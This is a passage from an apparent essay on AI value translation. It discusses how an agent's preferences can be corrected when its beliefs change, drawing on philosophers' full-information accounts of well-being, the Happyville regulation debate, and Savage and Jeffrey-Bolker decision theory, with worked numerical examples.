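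By his old beliefs and values, Fred would have wanted his later self to let the evidence change his choice rather than keep choosing A. Before anyone opened a box, he valued always taking A at 0.8. He valued looking first and then taking the box with the diamond at 1, assuming he trusted his eyes.

But much of the case for deferring to the old beliefs disappears when an agent is dealing with its own earlier self instead of with Fred. A helper can explain itself to Fred, show him the open box and accept his refusal, while an earlier self can't hear an explanation or complain that someone has misdescribed its views. The later self has to imagine the earlier self's answer, and may want a particular one. What the earlier self said about future changes of mind is still useful evidence, though it can't substitute for consent.

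The later self also has good reason to think the old belief false. In the dispute over the plan, the person can't inspect the helper's evidence and has to wonder whether the helper is wrong. Later Fred, by contrast, usually remembers everything earlier Fred knew and has also looked in the box. If he deferred to his earlier guess, he would be ignoring the only difference between them, which is that he now knows more.

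This doesn't hold for every change of mind. Someone about to visit a persuasive sect might tell a friend, "If I come back wanting to give them my house, don't let me." That person has judged in advance that the beliefs they would come back with would be poor evidence. If they do come back converted, the old instruction is a good reason to wait, however certain they now feel.

A different problem arises when the old model can't represent what the agent discovers. The corridor agent's old probabilities don't determine what it would have wanted if it found a fifth place. Demski sees a similar gap between a person and a helper. The person may be unable to conceive of important possibilities, and the helper's evidence may contain parts that no human could understand. He suggests judging a compact description of the helper's policy, but isn't satisfied with this, partly because it's unclear what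 would make such a description correct. A living person could at least try to learn the new terms, which an earlier self cannot do.

### Clean water in Happyville

Economists have argued about a similar choice for an entire town. In *Trouble in Happyville*, Portney (1992) puts the reader in charge of environmental protection for 1,000 adults whose drinking water contains a natural contaminant. They all think it may be causing the town's above-average cancer rate, and each is truly willing to pay $1,000 a year to have it removed.

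The ten best risk assessors in the world, some of whom work for an anti-cancer campaign group, find no sign that the contaminant causes cancer, even at much higher doses. They can't prove that it is harmless, but they would stake their reputations on it. The Director has explained this repeatedly and skilfully, but the residents distrust all government officials, so they remain unconvinced and frightened. Portney asks whether the annual benefits of removing the contaminant are $1,000,000, zero or something in between, and leaves readers to answer.

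Unlike the people in Demski's example, the residents have had plenty of time to hear the other side. If the Director judged by their probabilities, the expert reports would have little effect, because the residents don't trust the person who passes them on. Policy alignment would therefore favour the treatment system, while correction would not, at least as far as cancer is concerned.

Salanié and Treich (2009), in *Regulation in Happyville*, call a Director populist if he maximises welfare according to the citizens' beliefs and paternalistic if he does so according to his own. When citizens wrongly fear that their water is unsafe, the populist invests in treating it. The paternalist may too, because he has to allow for how citizens will respond to his decision. Suppose frightened residents each spend $400 a year on bottled water, and treatment would cost each of them $300 a year. If treatment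 persuaded them to drink tap water again, each would save $100 a year, even though the water was safe all along.

A Director who thinks the residents are wrong must therefore still use their beliefs to predict what they will do, which can lead to odd recommendations. In *Beneficial safety decreases*, Grüne-Yanoff and Rosencrantz (2010) model people whose biased judgement leads them to take bigger risks than they intend, and argue that a regulator who cares about their welfare should sometimes make their surroundings seem less safe. *Regulating an agent with different beliefs* finds that in many situations the best change in regulation depends on how far people's beliefs are from the regulator's, not on whether they overestimate or underestimate the risk.

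Fear is also harmful in itself. Partly for this reason, Johansson-Stenman (2008), in *Mad cows, terrorism and junk food*, makes well-being depend on perceived risk as well as objective risk. In an earlier version of the argument, *Should policy be concerned with objective or subjective risks?*, Johansson-Stenman assumes that policy should serve people's expected welfare rather than their preferences as such, and accepts that this is sometimes paternalistic. If a resident would pay $850 to avoid cancer and $150 to stop being afraid, the $850 buys nothing, but the $150 buys real relief. On these invented figures, treatment would benefit the town by $150,000 a year for as long as the fear would otherwise last, provided that treatment ends it.

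Other economists put less weight on what mistaken people would pay. Viscusi and Gayer (2016), in *Rational Benefit Assessment for an Irrational World*, propose valuing benefits as if people were informed and rational. They note that passengers' overestimates of the danger of flying aren't a reason to tighten airline safety standards.

Real surveys suggest that the residents' $1,000 might not reflect their own beliefs very well. Viscusi, Huber and Bell (2020), in *The Perception and Excessive Valuation of Small, Publicized Drinking Water Risks*, asked people about a chemical in plastic bottles, a herbicide and traces of prescription drugs. Those who thought they faced high risks were willing to pay more, but even people who were unsure whether they were exposed offered excessively large sums. If an offer barely depends on how likely the person thinks the harm is, it isn't much of a guide to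 their beliefs and values combined. Demski's formula assumes that a person's probabilities are coherent, and he accepts that real people's probably are not.

Portney's second question supposes instead that the contaminant came from industry, that a survey produced the figure of $1,000, and that someone has sued the polluter. Would a reader who put the benefits at $1,000,000 a year also support damages of the same amount? Many people would presumably hesitate, though they might be happy to let the town spend its own money on treatment. Those two reactions make sense together if the residents' willingness to pay gives them a claim to decide how to spend their money, but much less sense if it measures how badly the contaminant has harmed them.

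### Whether a false belief can carry a value

Suppose somebody the residents trust convinces them that the water is safe. They would stop fearing it, buying bottled water and demanding treatment. The Director's reasons for building the plant depended on the residents still holding a false belief, and on his having no acceptable way to override them while they did. None of this suggests that they value removing a harmless substance. If some of them still wanted the plant because they like the idea of pure water or don't want officials deciding what is in it, that wish would be a value, and a translation should keep it.

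Psychologists disagree about how often beliefs about risk express values of this kind. Christiansen and Hallsson (2017) compare two theories in *Democratic Decision Making and the Psychology of Risk*. According to the first, false beliefs about risk are blunders that people would recognise if they thought harder. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein uses this theory to argue for leaving policy to experts. According to the second, which the legal scholar Dan Kahan defends, people weigh evidence in ways that protect their view of how society should work. Kahan and his colleagues infer that a democracy should treat such beliefs much as it treats values.

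The second theory explains some patterns better. In survey figures that Christiansen and Hallsson cite, 15 percent of conservative Republicans and 79 percent of liberal Democrats accepted that humans are warming the climate. People's views on nuclear power and gun control also line up with their views on climate, which a difference in carefulness would not easily explain. Christiansen and Hallsson think this kind of reasoning is at work in most politically prominent disputes about risk. Yet they reject the inference that such beliefs should be treated as values are, calling it "largely false".

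It seems right to resist judging by the old beliefs and the old values together. If someone thinks a factory is safe because they dislike government interference, the dislike is a value, but whether the factory is safe is a question of fact. Whoever translates the person's preferences into the improved world model can use the belief as evidence of the dislike, preserve the dislike, and correct the belief. Keeping the belief would leave the person less able to protect themselves from the factory and no freer.

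Wei Dai, who suggested the name "policy alignment", raises a case where this separation might fail. If probabilities measure something objective, such as how real each possible world is, he would want an AI to use its greater intellect to find the right ones. But if they measure how much a person cares about each possible world, perhaps the AI should learn that person's probabilities and use them. In that case, replacing the person's probabilities could change their values. This would be a reason to respect old beliefs for their content, but it does little to justify respecting Fred's guess about the boxes, because Fred himself would stop relying on it as soon as he looked inside.

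## How much information a correction should add

When Fred looks in the boxes, he learns one fact, which is enough to reverse his ranking of them. He still doesn't know where the diamond came from, what a jeweller would pay for it, or how he would feel about it after forty years. A correction could fix only his mistake about the boxes, or it could also supply this other information. Philosophers disagree about how much to add, even when they accept that the mistake shouldn't decide what is good for Fred.

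The smallest correction replaces a belief that the agent now knows to be false with a true one. Removing the false belief isn't always enough. If there were a third box, C, telling Fred only that A is empty would leave him guessing between B and C. Williams's view is close to this minimal correction. As Sobel points out, Williams wants the agent to avoid false beliefs but doesn't ask for full information.

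A larger correction adds every fact relevant to the choice, as Harsanyi does when he defines true preferences. Suppose Fred also learns that a thief took the diamond from his neighbour. He had no false belief about this, because he had never thought about it, but it may change whether he wants the diamond. The obvious test of relevance is whether a fact would change the agent's ranking, but we can't apply it without first working out how the agent would respond.

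The largest correction gives the agent full information, including what each possible life would be like to live. Sobel traces this idea to John Stuart Mill, who thought that if someone fully acquainted with two things prefers one for its own sake, leaving morality aside, that one is better for them. Henry Sidgwick later required a perfect forecast of each option, including how it would feel. Railton's fully informed adviser is another version of the idea.

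| Correction | What Fred learns | What he can then rank |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the false belief | The diamond is in B | The two boxes |
| Add every relevant fact | A thief took it from his neighbour | Keeping it, returning it, leaving it alone |
| Inform him fully | What it would be like to live as a collector, as a monk who owns nothing, and so on | Whole lives |

The philosopher David Lewis is harder to place on a scale from less information to more, because he wanted the ideal judge to have perfectly accurate powers of imagination but not to know every true proposition. "More information" can therefore mean more facts or a better grasp of what living with those facts would be like. Most of the problems with full information come from the second kind.

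### One judge and many lives

Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that the full-information approach is unworkable. The argument, as *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* and other summaries present it, goes roughly like this:

1. Only someone who has experienced certain lives can judge how good they are.
2. Experiencing one life can leave a person unable to experience another without bias.
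3. So a fully informed judge must either live the lives one after another and remember them, or forget each life before starting the next.
4. A judge who remembers the earlier lives won't experience the later ones as the actual person would.
5. A judge who forgets must recover all the memories at the end, and will then look back on each life from a standpoint very different from the one they had while living it.
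6. So no single standpoint gives the judge an accurate first-hand view of every life.

Sobel gives the example of first kisses. Someone who wanted to compare ten possible first kisses could experience only one of them as a first kiss, because after that they would no longer be someone who had never kissed anyone.

A judge who forgets thousands of lives and then recovers the memories might go insane. We could require the judge to stay sane, but perhaps anyone similar enough to the actual person to speak for them would go insane. A judge used to magnificent lives might also see the actual person's life as people see life after a severe brain injury, and conclude that the person would be better off dead. The judge would be reacting to the contrast, and the life might be perfectly good.

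A person's outlook also changes over the years, so the informed version of someone at twenty may give different advice from the informed version at sixty. Choosing one of them seems arbitrary, and combining their advice requires deciding how much weight to give each one's wishes.

*Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* suggests replacing the single judge with a parliament. A machine would simulate several versions of the person, who start from different times and develop along different paths, and let them vote and trade. No version has to forget anything, and voting combines their views. But no member has lived all the lives, so each may misjudge the ones they haven't lived, and if most paths lead to madness, most randomly selected members could be mad. According to the article, a parliament could still be useful for finding out what a person values, since errors that would rule it out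 as a definition of value are tolerable in a method of discovery.

Gwern makes a related reply in *Against utilitarianism*, a summary of the debate. Sobel's argument works only if the ideal judge must never make a mistake. But for almost any moral system, one can construct a situation in which a follower might make a mistake, so this requirement would rule out far more than full-information theories. If the judge may sometimes be wrong, having only a partial view of some lives does not disqualify the judge.

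A commenter there gives a simpler reply. If Alice spends a day reading a good book and Bob spends it being beaten up by angry baboons, anyone can see that Alice has the better day, so surely we can judge lives. Gwern answers that anyone can also see that a program consisting of the word "halt" will halt, but that this doesn't refute Turing's proof that no general method can tell, for every program, whether it will halt.

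Both have a point. A theory that defines a person's good as what their informed self would prefer has to rank every pair of lives or accept, as another commenter suggests, that some pairs have no ranking. An agent correcting its old preferences only has to compare the options it faces, and many of those comparisons are as easy as the Alice and Bob case.

Two 2006 philosophy theses that Gwern describes weaken the argument further. Stephen Campbell has the judge compare lives two at a time and accepts a ranking that is accurate but not perfectly precise, as people do with ice cream flavours. Anton Tupa attacks the argument's first step, doubting that knowing what a life is like from the inside adds anything important to a good description of it.

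Tupa seems right about many cases. If a reliable friend who knows my tastes tells me I would love pineapple, I can rank it above a banana without having tasted it. I know that I would enjoy it, but not what the enjoyment is like. The reply works less well for choices such as whether to have children, where there may be no reliable friend and the experience may change what the person cares about.

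The first step of the argument doesn't apply to Fred's correction, because he has seen both diamonds and empty boxes and doesn't need to live another life to know which he prefers.

### When the informed self cares about other things

Connie Rosati argues in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* that even if a fully informed self is possible, the actual person may have no reason to listen to it. Norlin (1995), in a review of the paper, breaks it into two arguments.

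The first starts from the requirement that a person's good must connect with what that person cares about. Suppose a woman freely points out her friends' faults. To fully understand what this is like for them, her informed self has to feel some of their discomfort, which takes empathy. If the woman has no empathy, her informed self cares about different things than she does. Telling her that an empathetic version of herself wants her to be quiet may move her no more than telling someone who hates chocolate that a chocolate-loving version of them would order chocolate pie.

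The second argument is closer to Sobel's. Unlike choosing between licorice and peach ice cream, choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of determined obtuseness changes the person who chooses, because each life develops some sensibilities and stifles others. To appreciate both lives, someone would have to change so completely from one to the other that they might have no settled character left with which to prefer either.

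Norlin thinks the second argument shows only that such a person is very hard to imagine. He treats it as an empirical question whether ordinary people would care about their informed selves' wishes. That is a fair description of what people would feel, but Rosati's worry still applies to anyone who doesn't care.

Railton separated the adviser from the person advised because the two need different things, but this separation doesn't help here. The woman's empathetic adviser can fully consider her situation and still want her to be quiet for the sake of her friends' feelings, which she doesn't share.

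Shemmer limits the adviser to what it could reliably convey to the person. In his view, the informed self can't reasonably want someone to have a desire that it would be irrational for them to have, so there must be a rational way for them to acquire it. The adviser could tell the tactless woman that her friends have started to avoid her, and she might care about that. But if she really has no empathy, the adviser may not be able to convey her friends' hurt to her as a reason.

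Rosati objects that the full-information account identifies people with their current motives, although someone may have ideals that conflict with those motives. Beaulieu (1997) replies that ideals are among a person's motives. If the woman wishes she were kinder, her empathetic self is closer to the person she wants to be, so she has a reason of her own to listen to that self. This reply doesn't help if she has no such wish, and the woman in Rosati's example doesn't.

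Rosati allows for correcting people's preferences with information. According to Norlin, her standard refers to "ordinary optimal conditions", in which a person is free of emotional distress and aware of the available information. He thinks she might accept an account that required people to know everything they are capable of knowing. Sobel describes another of her proposals, in which the desires that matter are those we would have under conditions we find authoritative when we are sober and aware.

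That proposal gives a usable limit. Fred already accepts that looking in a box is a good way to learn what it contains, so he has no reason to reject the preference he would form by looking. But he might reasonably refuse to be bound by what he would want after a thousand years of living other people's lives. Yudkowsky's measure of distance makes a similar distinction, though it depends on whether Fred would accept the answer, not on whether he would accept the conditions that produced it.

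### Lifetimes of study

Don Loeb's *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good* (1995) largely agrees with Sobel but puts more weight on practical obstacles. Gwern reports several of these. Learning enough about the options would take lifetimes, and a person's judgement might change each time they learned more. We could restrict the relevant information to the science of the person's own day, but then what was good for someone would depend implausibly on when they lived. For example, by the accepted medicine of 1840, a woman in labour had no reason to care whether her doctor had washed his hands, even though clean hands would have been good for her.

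Gwern replies that the theory concerns an ideal, and that what is too much for a human may be easy for a sufficiently powerful mind. He dismisses an appeal to the laws of psychology because human psychology is just one of many that physics allows.

Enlarging the judge's mind removes the need for lifetimes of study, which answers Loeb's objection. But the more we enlarge it, the less the judge resembles the person whose good is in question, and the stronger Rosati's objection becomes. The preferences of a mind that could absorb every science and imagine every life might have no more authority for Fred than a stranger's.

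Loeb's worry about the science of the day also applies to the smallest correction, since an agent can correct its preferences only with its current model. This would be a serious defect if the correction were meant to define what is good for the agent. But if the correction is used to estimate what the agent wants, it is no more provisional than the agent's other conclusions.

### Enoch's watch

All of this assumes that there is some reason to consult an informed version of the agent. David Enoch's *Why Idealize?* (2005) challenges philosophers to give that reason if they think desires make things good.

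He compares desires to the reading on a watch. If I want to know the time, it makes sense to charge the battery and clean the mechanism, because the time doesn't depend on the reading and a watch in good order is more likely to be right. But if the reading *made* it that time, no reading could be wrong, and cleaning the watch would be pointless. Likewise, if desires make things good, there seems to be no reason to improve them first. Someone who thinks informed desires are more likely to be right seems to believe that things are good or bad independently of desire, which is what they set out to deny.

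As Sobel presents him, Enoch doesn't think it is enough that informed desires give more sensible answers than actual ones. Anyone could build any number of theories to fit the sensible answers, so a good theory needs something else in its favour. He is also unpersuaded by the fact that people ordinarily try to imagine an option fully before deciding whether it would be good for them. He thinks they do so because they believe, perhaps wrongly, that they are tracking values that already exist.

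He exempts only philosophers who openly propose to replace the ordinary understanding of value with a better one. Sobel replies that many of the best-known defenders of informed desires, including Brandt and Railton, were doing that.

Sobel's main answer is that there is an independent fact to get right, but it is a fact about the option. To find out which ice cream someone likes best, we might have them cleanse their palate between flavours, make sure they are equally hungry each time and vary the order, so that they get an accurate impression of each flavour. We could do all this without knowing which flavour they ought to like, or even which flavour is which.

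If a desire rests on a false picture of an option, it is in a sense a desire for the option as the person wrongly imagines it. So if someone believes that desires make things good, that belief itself gives them a reason to prefer desires that respond to what their objects are really like. Sobel adds that a philosopher who wanted to rig the answers would be unlikely to choose a procedure whose results are so hard to know.

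This answer is convincing for Fred, because he preferred a box A with a diamond in it, and no such box A existed. It also suggests that a correction should give the agent enough information to have an accurate view of the option, and can leave out facts that don't change that view, such as the number of grains of sand on a distant beach.

But Sobel thinks an accurate view of an option includes what it would feel like, and he argued in 1994 that no judge could know this for every possible life. He acknowledges that his rationale gets weaker wherever we can't forecast how an option would feel, but he still considers informed desires the most plausible basis for an account of well-being. Others still defend such views, as in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare* (2025).

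The philosopher Dale Dorsey argues that critics and defenders have both failed to notice that idealisation can play very different roles in a theory of this kind. The ice cream test supports telling someone what is in box A, but it doesn't support giving them empathy they never had. Similarly, cleansing the palate is supposed to let someone taste the peach properly without giving them a liking for peaches.

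### Is the informed self needed?

Some philosophers think that a desire-fulfillment theory can rely on people's actual desires rather than their informed ones. Murphy (1999), in *The Simple Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, considers two reasons for using informed desires instead. People want some things only because they have false beliefs, and they fail to want other things because they lack true ones. He argues that neither is a good reason, because a theory based on actual desires can deal with these cases in a principled way.

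Heathwood (2005), in *The Problem of Defective Desires*, works out a version of such a theory in detail. It counts only basic desires, which in his usage are desires for something for its own sake. Getting what one wants adds to one's welfare in proportion to the strength of the desire, and failing to get it subtracts in the same way:

$$\text{welfare} = \sum \text{strength of satisfied desires} - \sum \text{strength of frustrated desires}$$

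His example is a thirsty man who wants to drink from a river, not knowing it is polluted. Suppose his desire to quench his thirst has a strength of 4, and being ill would frustrate other desires with a total strength of 20. His total is 4 − 20 = −16 if he drinks and −4 if he stays thirsty. Drinking is therefore worse for him, and we can conclude this without asking what he would want if he were informed.

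Heathwood denies that anything is wrong with the desire itself, because if both lives ended a few minutes after the choice, before any illness, the man who drank would have had a better few minutes than the man with the parched throat. Heathwood later applied the same distinction between good in itself and bad overall to the cherry pie.

He also requires that a person still want a thing while they have it. People often buy a gadget from a late-night advertisement and lose interest when it arrives, and on his theory having the gadget then does them no good. If they still want it, having it does benefit them, however manipulative the advertisement was.

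This theory gives the right result in Fred's case because he wanted box A only as a means to the diamond. The requirement that he still want what he gets would have excluded box A anyway, since he stops wanting it when he sees that it's empty.

The theory doesn't rely on informed desires, but applying it still requires information. To work out which desires an action will satisfy, someone has to know that the river is polluted or that the diamond is in B. So in practice Heathwood's method closely resembles the simplest correction, which keeps the agent's old utilities and replaces its probabilities. When Fred's actual desires and the location of the diamond are enough to determine the answer, there is no need to consider what he would want if he were informed.

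Correcting a preference is harder when a false belief is part of what someone wants. Suppose Fred has heard that his father dug up a certain diamond. He wants it as his father's diamond and has no interest in any other stone. His desire is basic, because he doesn't want the diamond as a means to anything else. But what he heard is false, since his father never went near a mine.

On Heathwood's theory, a desire is satisfied when what the person wants to be true is true. Fred can therefore satisfy a desire to have this stone by taking it home, but nothing he does will satisfy a desire to have a stone that his father dug up. While Fred believed the story, he had no reason to distinguish the two, so his actual desire may not clearly be for one rather than the other.

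If Fred learns the truth, we can see whether he loses interest in the stone or is still attached to it. If he never learns it, we have to ask how he would react if he did. That means relying on a hypothetical informed Fred, which the theory was supposed to avoid.

The philosopher Donald Hubin offers a way to limit this problem. As Sobel reports, Hubin thinks that disappointment on getting something is evidence that the person didn't want it for its own sake, but isn't what makes this true. Likewise, Fred's imagined reaction to the truth about his father could be evidence of what he wants now. That seems the best reading of the case, though the evidence can mislead, because the shock might change what he wants as well as reveal it. Either way, he needs to hear one fact about his father but doesn't need to know what it is like to be a monk.

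Enoch isn't satisfied with Hubin's approach either. In a note that Sobel quotes, he asks why desires for things for their own sake should count when other desires don't, and he considers this exactly the same kind of challenge. Fred's case is easy to answer because he himself gives up the desire for box A once he knows it won't get him the diamond. Sobel adds that if every actual desire had authority, so would desires that people themselves disown. That would be a strange result for a view that was attractive because it didn't alienate people from their own good.

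Heathwood thinks his simple theory is probably false for a different reason, which is that people can want things that have nothing to do with their own lives. In Derek Parfit's example, someone meets a stranger on a train and hopes the stranger will succeed, then never hears of them again. If the stranger succeeds, the person who hoped for it does not seem any better off. This is a serious problem for a theory of welfare but not for value translation, which has to preserve what an agent wants when its world model changes, whether or not the agent benefits.

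### Many facts, the same values

In a passage that Gwern quotes, Murphy suggests that a theory that requires less information might escape Sobel's and Rosati's criticisms. A new world model may add too much information to fit such a theory, because it can replace thousands of beliefs at once. Someone who learns modern chemistry, for example, can't choose to learn only the part that bears on one old preference.

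But those criticisms are mainly about how becoming informed changes whoever does the ranking, not about the number of facts learned. A correction that keeps the old utilities fixed avoids that problem, however many probabilities it replaces. A machine could learn the position of every atom in both of Fred's boxes and still rank the boxes by his old utilities, without having to live or forget any lives, acquire new sympathies or find Fred's existence pitiful.

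Keeping utilities fixed doesn't answer the objection about time, because someone still has to choose which utilities to keep. Learning the same fact about her grandmother would have made Clara give up the cello at nine but not at thirty-nine, because her values had changed. For an agent whose world model has just changed, the natural choice is the values it held immediately before the change, since those are the ones it has to translate, though they may still contain an older mistake.

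Rosati's objection also applies where the old utilities don't cover what the new model describes. The diamond machine, for example, has no old utility for a carbon-14 diamond. It has to form a new preference, and which one it forms might depend on how it learns about carbon. A person who has never tasted pineapple can often rely on a more general desire for food they enjoy, but the machine may have no general desire that settles what counts as a diamond.

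## Why past choices do not show which preferences depended on belief

Anyone who corrects a preference by keeping an agent's old utilities and replacing its probabilities has to separate the two first. This is easy in Fred's case only because we are told that he wanted a diamond and guessed that it was in box A. Someone who only saw him take the box would know neither of these things. Demski likes policy alignment partly because it doesn't require separating beliefs from values, as this correction does. Past choices don't determine how to separate them.

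### Judgements that no fact would change

The economist Amartya Sen drew a distinction between basic and non-basic value judgements in *The Nature and Classes of Prescriptive Judgments* (1967). As the philosopher Hilary Putnam recounts in *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy and Other Essays* (2004), Sen calls a judgement basic to a person if no conceivable revision of their factual assumptions would make them give it up. (Heathwood's basic desires are different. Fred wanted his father's diamond for its own sake, but he might lose interest if he learned that his father never dug it up.)

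In one of Sen's examples, someone says that a rise in national income means a better economic situation. We can ask whether they would still say so if the poor had become poorer and the rich a lot richer. If not, the judgement is non-basic. In another example, someone says that the government should not let the money supply grow faster than national output, because of their theory about what causes inflation. If we refute the theory, they may fall back on the judgement that the government should do nothing that leads to inflation. That judgement may also rest on a factual assumption, in which case we can repeat the process and hope to reach a basic one.

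Sen doesn't think we can ever be sure that a judgement is basic, meaning that no change in factual beliefs would alter it. We could ask the person, but nobody has considered every conceivable set of facts. We could also describe imaginary facts to them. If they change their mind, the judgement is not basic, but if they don't, some fact we haven't tried might still change it. Sen uses this against the economist Lionel Robbins, who thought that people who disagree about the morality of charging interest have nothing left to argue about. Robbins had no way of knowing that their judgements were basic. An opponent of interest might, for instance, object only because they believe it usually ruins borrowers.

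Describing outcomes in more detail doesn't remove the problem. Savage gave a refreshing swim with friends as an example of an outcome. Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, points out that a swimmer might get cramp, so how much someone wants the swim depends on how likely they think cramp is. How bad it would be to swim and get cramp depends in turn on the chance of drowning. Broome allows that the value of a complete possible world, with every fact filled in, might not depend on any belief. But nobody has ever chosen between two complete worlds, so no record of choices contains a preference between them.

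To correct an agent's preferences, we need to know less than Sen's definition requires. If the agent has changed its mind about where a diamond is, we need to know only whether it would keep its preference after that change, not whether some discovery about the diamond market would reverse it. Even this question is about what the agent would prefer under beliefs it didn't hold when it made its past choices.

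### Low probability and low concern

Expected utility multiplies each probability by a utility, so a choice depends only on the products. *Policy Alignment* gives the example of an agent that wants to maximise love and seems to ignore evidence that love isn't real. The agent may think this possibility extremely unlikely, or it may take the possibility seriously but not care what happens in a world without love. It acts the same way in both cases, but it has a belief to correct only in the first.

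Bets have the same ambiguity. Suppose Nadia's brother is about to have an operation, and she can choose one of two tickets. One pays $100 if the operation succeeds, and the other pays $100 if it fails. She takes the first. The table shows two explanations for her choice, with invented numbers.

| | Operation succeeds | Operation fails |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation 1: probability | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Explanation 1: utility of $100 | 1 | 1 |
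| Explanation 2: probability | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Explanation 2: utility of $100 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Product, on either explanation | 0.75 | 0.25 |

On the first explanation, Nadia is optimistic about the operation. On the second, she thinks the odds are even, but money would mean less to her without her brother to share it with. More bets would not help if the two explanations differ in the same way for every prize. For any positive numbers k(s), one for each state s, we can multiply the probability of the state by k(s) and divide all the utilities in that state by the same number:

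$$P(s)\,U(x, s) = \big[P(s)\,k(s)\big] \times \left[\frac{U(x, s)}{k(s)}\right]$$

The new probabilities must still add up to 1, but otherwise they can be chosen freely. Every product stays the same, so the agent makes the same choices between bets.

### What Savage had to assume

Savage's theorem derives a single set of probabilities from a person's preferences between acts, if those preferences satisfy his axioms. But according to *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making*, the probabilities are unique only on the assumption that an act with the same outcome in every state also has the same utility in every state. The axioms don't imply this assumption. Without it, infinitely many sets of probabilities fit the same preferences, and no choice can test whether Savage's set describes what the person believes.

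The result also depends on what we count as the same outcome. Suppose a trader is indifferent between a ticket that pays $1 if two countries sign a treaty and one that pays $2 if they don't. The trader knows that a dollar will be worth £1 with a treaty and 50p without one, and cares only about average winnings. If we assume that a dollar has the same utility either way, the trader's probability for the treaty must be two thirds. If we instead assume that a pound has the same utility either way, the probability must be a half, because each ticket pays £1 if it wins. We can't get either assumption from the trader's choices.

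Under Savage's assumption, $100 is worth the same to Nadia whatever happens, so her choice of ticket would mean that she is an optimist. If a surgeon then puts the chance of success at 0.5, an adviser who uses the first explanation will tell her to be indifferent between the tickets. But if the second explanation is right, she agreed with the surgeon all along and has good reason to keep the ticket she chose.

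We could treat "$100 with my brother alive" and "$100 with my brother dead" as different outcomes, which fits Savage's demand that outcomes be specific. But his theory also requires preferences between acts that attach any outcome to any state, so Nadia would have to say how much she would like to have $100 and a living brother in the state where her brother dies. Broome notes that theories like Savage's rely on such causally impossible gambles, such as a coin toss that settles tomorrow's weather.

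Economists disagree about how serious this is. Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, rejects two common claims, that all models of belief are equally exposed to the problem and that it is solvable only when the person can influence how the uncertainty turns out. But he has argued elsewhere that any complete solution must use preferences that go beyond choices. Mononen, in *State Dependent Utility and Ambiguity*, shows that choices often determine both beliefs and utilities when people depart from expected utility in how they treat ambiguity, meaning uncertainty about the probabilities themselves. Real people often do, which makes them easier to interpret than an agent that follows expected utility theory perfectly.

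### The Jeffrey-Bolker transformation

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey developed a version of decision theory without impossible gambles. In his theory, an agent ranks propositions by how much it would like them to be true. Each proposition A has a probability P(A) and a value V(A). If A and B can't both be true, the value of "A or B" is an average:

$$V(A \text{ or } B) = \frac{P(A)\,V(A) + P(B)\,V(B)}{P(A) + P(B)}$$

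The mathematician Ethan Bolker proved when two different pairs of probabilities and values represent exactly the same preferences. They do so when four numbers a, b, c and d turn one pair into the other:

$$P'(A) = P(A)\,\big(cV(A) + d\big), \qquad V'(A) = \frac{aV(A) + b}{cV(A) + d}$$

The numbers have to meet three conditions:

- ad − bc must be positive, or the ranking would reverse or collapse.
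- cV(T) + d must equal 1, where T is a proposition that is certain to be true, so that the new probabilities still add up to 1.
- cV(A) + d must be positive for every proposition the agent ranks, so that no probability becomes zero or negative.

Bolker's theorem also assumes that every proposition can be divided into more specific ones, so it has no final outcomes of the kind Savage used.

Suppose Nadia is wondering whether to open a café. If she does, success and failure are equally likely, with values of 1 and −1. Keeping her job has a value of 0, so she is indifferent between the two. Take a = 1, b = 0, c = 0.5 and d = 1. All three conditions hold because ad − bc is 1, the overall value V(T) is 0 so cV(T) + d is 1, and the smallest value of cV(A) + d is 0.5. The new probabilities are 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75 for success and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for failure. The new values are 1/1.5 = 2/3 and −1/0.5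 = −2.

On the original description, Nadia is neutral about the café's chances and would mind failure as much as she would enjoy success. On the new one, she is an optimist who dreads failure three times as much as she looks forward to success. The café still has an expected value of 0.75 × 2/3 − 0.25 × 2 = 0, and her job is still worth 0, so she is still indifferent. She also still ranks success above her job and her job above failure. Her other preferences stay the same too, because for any two propositions

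$$V'(A) - V'(B) = \frac{(ad - bc)\,\big(V(A) - V(B)\big)}{\big(cV(A) + d\big)\big(cV(B) + d\big)}$$

and the conditions make everything on the right positive except V(A) − V(B). The difference in value therefore keeps its sign.

### Correcting an optimist who may not be one

Suppose a bank has studied thousands of similar cafés and knows how often they succeed. It tries to correct Nadia's ranking by keeping her values and replacing her probabilities with its own. The table shows the café's resulting value under each description, compared with 0 for her job.

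| Bank's probability of success | Original description | Transformed description |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | −0.67 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.4 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

If the bank's figure is 0.6, the correction implies that Nadia should open the café under one description and keep her job under the other. The implications conflict in this way for any figure between 0.5 and 0.75. At exactly 0.5, the descriptions differ on whether Nadia made a mistake. Under the original description she already had the odds right, while under the other she had badly overestimated them and only her dread of failure kept her from opening the café.

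The disagreement disappears if Nadia learns from the bank's research instead of adopting its number. Suppose the research matters to her only as evidence and, on the original description, raises her probability of success from 0.5 to 0.6. On the transformed description, the same evidence raises her probability from 0.75 to about 0.82, making the café worth about 0.18. She opens it on both descriptions. In general, if an agent updates on evidence by conditionalisation, its ranking afterwards is the same on every description that fits its preferences. This is because probability and probability times value update by the same rule, so the agent's preferences already determine how it will respond. Vladimir Nesov's *Bayesian Utility* (2009) gives this explanation and presents a similar way of mixing probability and utility.

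The problem comes from replacing an agent's probabilities with figures from somewhere else. An agent that changes its world model may have to do this, because its old model assigned no probability to the things the new one describes. The corridor agent, for instance, had no view about what it would do if it learned of a fifth place. A helper who uses its own knowledge to correct somebody else is in the same position as the bank.

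The two descriptions also agree if the new facts make the outcome certain. Under both, Nadia would open the café if she were certain it would succeed and keep her job if she were certain it would fail. Similarly, under any description that fits all of Fred's preferences between propositions, he would choose box B once he was certain the diamond was there. But his record contains only one choice and doesn't include his preferences about what to do if the diamond is in B.

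### How much freedom the transformation leaves

An agent's preferences do limit which beliefs we can attribute to it. If the agent is indifferent between learning that a proposition is true and things as they stand, every description that fits its preferences gives that proposition the same probability. This holds, for example, for the outcome of a coin toss that nobody has bet on. The ambiguity affects only beliefs about things the agent cares about, but those are usually the beliefs a correction is meant to address.

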